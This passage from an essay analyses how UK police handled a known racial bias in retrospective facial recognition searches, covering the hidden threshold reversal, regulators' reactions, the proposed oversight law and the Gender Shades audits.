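The estimate could still be badly wrong because the test photographs were sharp. A blurred security camera picture will score lower even when the right person is in the database, so a high threshold will discard more true matches. If the pictures were bad enough, most of the 42 could have been correct.

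Police Scotland searched the database 3,813 times in 2023–24, before the threshold changed, and 57 of those searches (1.5%) produced a positive match or a lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If other forces had the same success rate, the higher threshold can't have lost them more than one or two useful leads per 100 searches. But Scotland's rate was low partly because of poor images, and the Metropolitan Police, which made 31,078 searches that year, may have done better.

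Even 1.5% would come to about 4,500 leads a year nationally, and halving that number would be a real loss to victims of crime.

Police could have investigated a random sample of 400 of the matches that the higher threshold removed. This would have estimated the proportion that were correct to within about five percentage points, and shown which groups the wrong matches came from. If 20 of the 400 were correct, the lower threshold would add 19 wrong matches for every correct one. Police might still have chosen the lower threshold for murders or missing people, and a higher one for shoplifting. Without a count like this, the NPCC documents can show that forces got fewer matches, but not that they solved fewer crimes.

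### The people who had not been told

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on 5 December 2025. In the statement, its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

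Police and crime commissioners, the local officials who hold forces to account, were harsher. Four of them wrote in a statement from their association, the APCC (2025), that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. They acknowledged there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to luck rather than design. They also complained that police had known about the failures for some time without telling the affected communities.

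That statement came out before the journalists revealed the reversal. Afterwards, the campaign group Liberty (2025), whose investigations unit had worked on the story, called it "deeply troubling" that police had kept using a system they knew was biased. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is only useful if its users accept the bias.

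The secrecy is a problem even if the NPCC chose the right threshold. In 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing any investigation with a suitable image (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*). In March 2025 a Scottish review judged the searches lawful and ethical but ineffective (Scottish Police Authority, *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner annual update*, 2025). If these reviewers didn't know about the laboratory's findings, they based their advice and assurance on incomplete evidence.

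The oversight post of biometrics commissioner for England and Wales was empty for almost a year until November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Five bodies had some responsibility for police face recognition, an arrangement the government itself considered inefficient.

### What had changed by the end of 2026

The consultation closed in February 2026, and the government responded in November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes a law that would govern the technology and create a single independent oversight body. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies will need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, the new body could seek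 a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

Parliament has not yet passed this law. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but identifies several gaps in it. Webster wants to know who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, which safeguards will be in the law itself, and whether the new body will have enough money.

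The ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out, so a second audit would be more informative than their acceptance.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement software to be in operation during 2026, but forces will now be able to adopt it from 2027. Until they do, they will be searching with software that police chiefs have known to be biased since 2024. The government describes the replacement as "without bias", but an error-free test on 401 volunteers is not enough to establish that.

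The threshold also seems to have stayed low. CaraComp reports inspection figures showing that police made 291,341 face searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match, up from 56% before the NPCC's order. If police had gone back to the stricter setting as soon as the laboratory's report came out, so that only 14% of searches in the last four months returned a match, the figure for the whole year would have been only about 71% even if every search in the first eight months had returned one. Police could have made a smaller or later change, but the Home Office's announcement in November 2026 mentions neither.

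### Who could commission, publish and stop

Several separate powers determined what happened to the laboratory's finding.

| Power | Who held it in 2024 | What is planned |
|---|---|---|
| Commission a test | The Home Office and police | Independent tests for bias become compulsory |
| Publish the results | The Home Office, as the laboratory's client | The announcement mentions no duty to publish |
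| Change the threshold | The NPCC | Police, as a matter of operational policy |
| Stop the searches | The Home Office, forces or a regulator that knew of the problem | A new body could also seek an injunction |
| Step in if nobody acts | Nobody had a clear duty | The new body could take enforcement action |

The laboratory was independent, but its clients were the department that supplied the tool and the police who used it. They learned about the bias in their own system and could decide when to tell others. The ICO can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, but it couldn't act on a bias it didn't know about. A contract could solve this by setting a publication date before the test begins and requiring that regulators receive the results at the same time as the client.

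The police will have similar control over the replacement software's threshold. The Home Office says they can consider national changes to the software's settings as a matter of operational policy. The NPCC's 2024 order was also operational policy, and it lasted a month. A stronger rule would keep the safer setting until a named official published the reasons for lowering it and an estimate of how many correct and incorrect matches the change would add.

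Police do sometimes pause face recognition on their own initiative. Before the regulator arrived to audit it, Essex Police found possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its live face recognition cameras, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). One force can switch off its own cameras without consulting the others, and it gives up less by doing so than all forces would by restricting a search tool they have relied on for a decade.

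Gikay (2026), in a response to the consultation, argues against bans and pauses because they prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that good regulation needs. This is a fair objection to an outright ban, but not to raising a threshold, which leaves the tool in use. Police use also produces evidence only if officers record what happened after each match, which the inspectors found they don't always do.

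### Publicity without authority

Outsiders with no official power have sometimes got a biased system fixed. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies in the published results. The worst system misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test about a year after the original measurements and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

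| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved. The comparison with Kairos and Amazon suggests that publicity helped, but nobody had tested those two earlier, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors would probably use, and could have tuned their software to do well on them. Still, improvements this large at all three companies would be a surprising coincidence if publicity had no effect.

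Publicity had advantages in that case that it lacks in policing. The companies had competitors, so a customer who read the audit could switch, whereas police have no competitors and the people at risk from a false match aren't their customers. The companies also gave up nothing by fixing the bias, because better software made fewer errors overall. The only quick remedy for police, a higher threshold, left them with fewer matches.

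The NPCC had the authority to act quickly, and it ordered every police force to use a stricter threshold while the public knew nothing about the bias. It then reversed the order, and nobody outside could object because the matter was still secret. Publication led to an inspection and questions from regulators, but it does not appear to have restored the stricter threshold. New York's hiring law had a similar weakness, since it relied on published audits and the city barely enforced it. Publicity is probably enough when a fix is easy and customers can leave, but somebody also needs the power to impose a fix that has drawbacks for the user.

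### Cover for a decision, or a record of it

Critics of ethics washing say that reviews help organisations deflect criticism of decisions they have already taken. Parts of this case fit that description. The Home Office commissioned the test alongside a drive to increase face searches, and published the results on the day it began consulting on a law to support wider use. It could truthfully point to an independent test, reissued training and updated equality assessments, but none of these changed which faces the software returned.

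Supporters of written reviews usually argue that they give people something to challenge later, and a 2020 case about police face recognition supports them. The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, whose face the force's live cameras had probably scanned. The judges found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient, which helped Bridges win. They also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested face recognition software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police.

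In the database case too, nobody outside the police would know about the reversal or the fall from 56% to 14% without the NPCC's documents. Academics have built tools for judging the police from outside, such as the scorecard in *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022), and these are far more useful when there are documents to score.

But people can't use a record they don't know exists. The laboratory's report was published about 14 months after the NPCC's reversal, and at 25,000 searches a month, police ran about 350,000 in that time. Anyone they wrongly investigated after one of those searches could have used the laboratory's findings to challenge the match, but had no way of knowing to ask for them.
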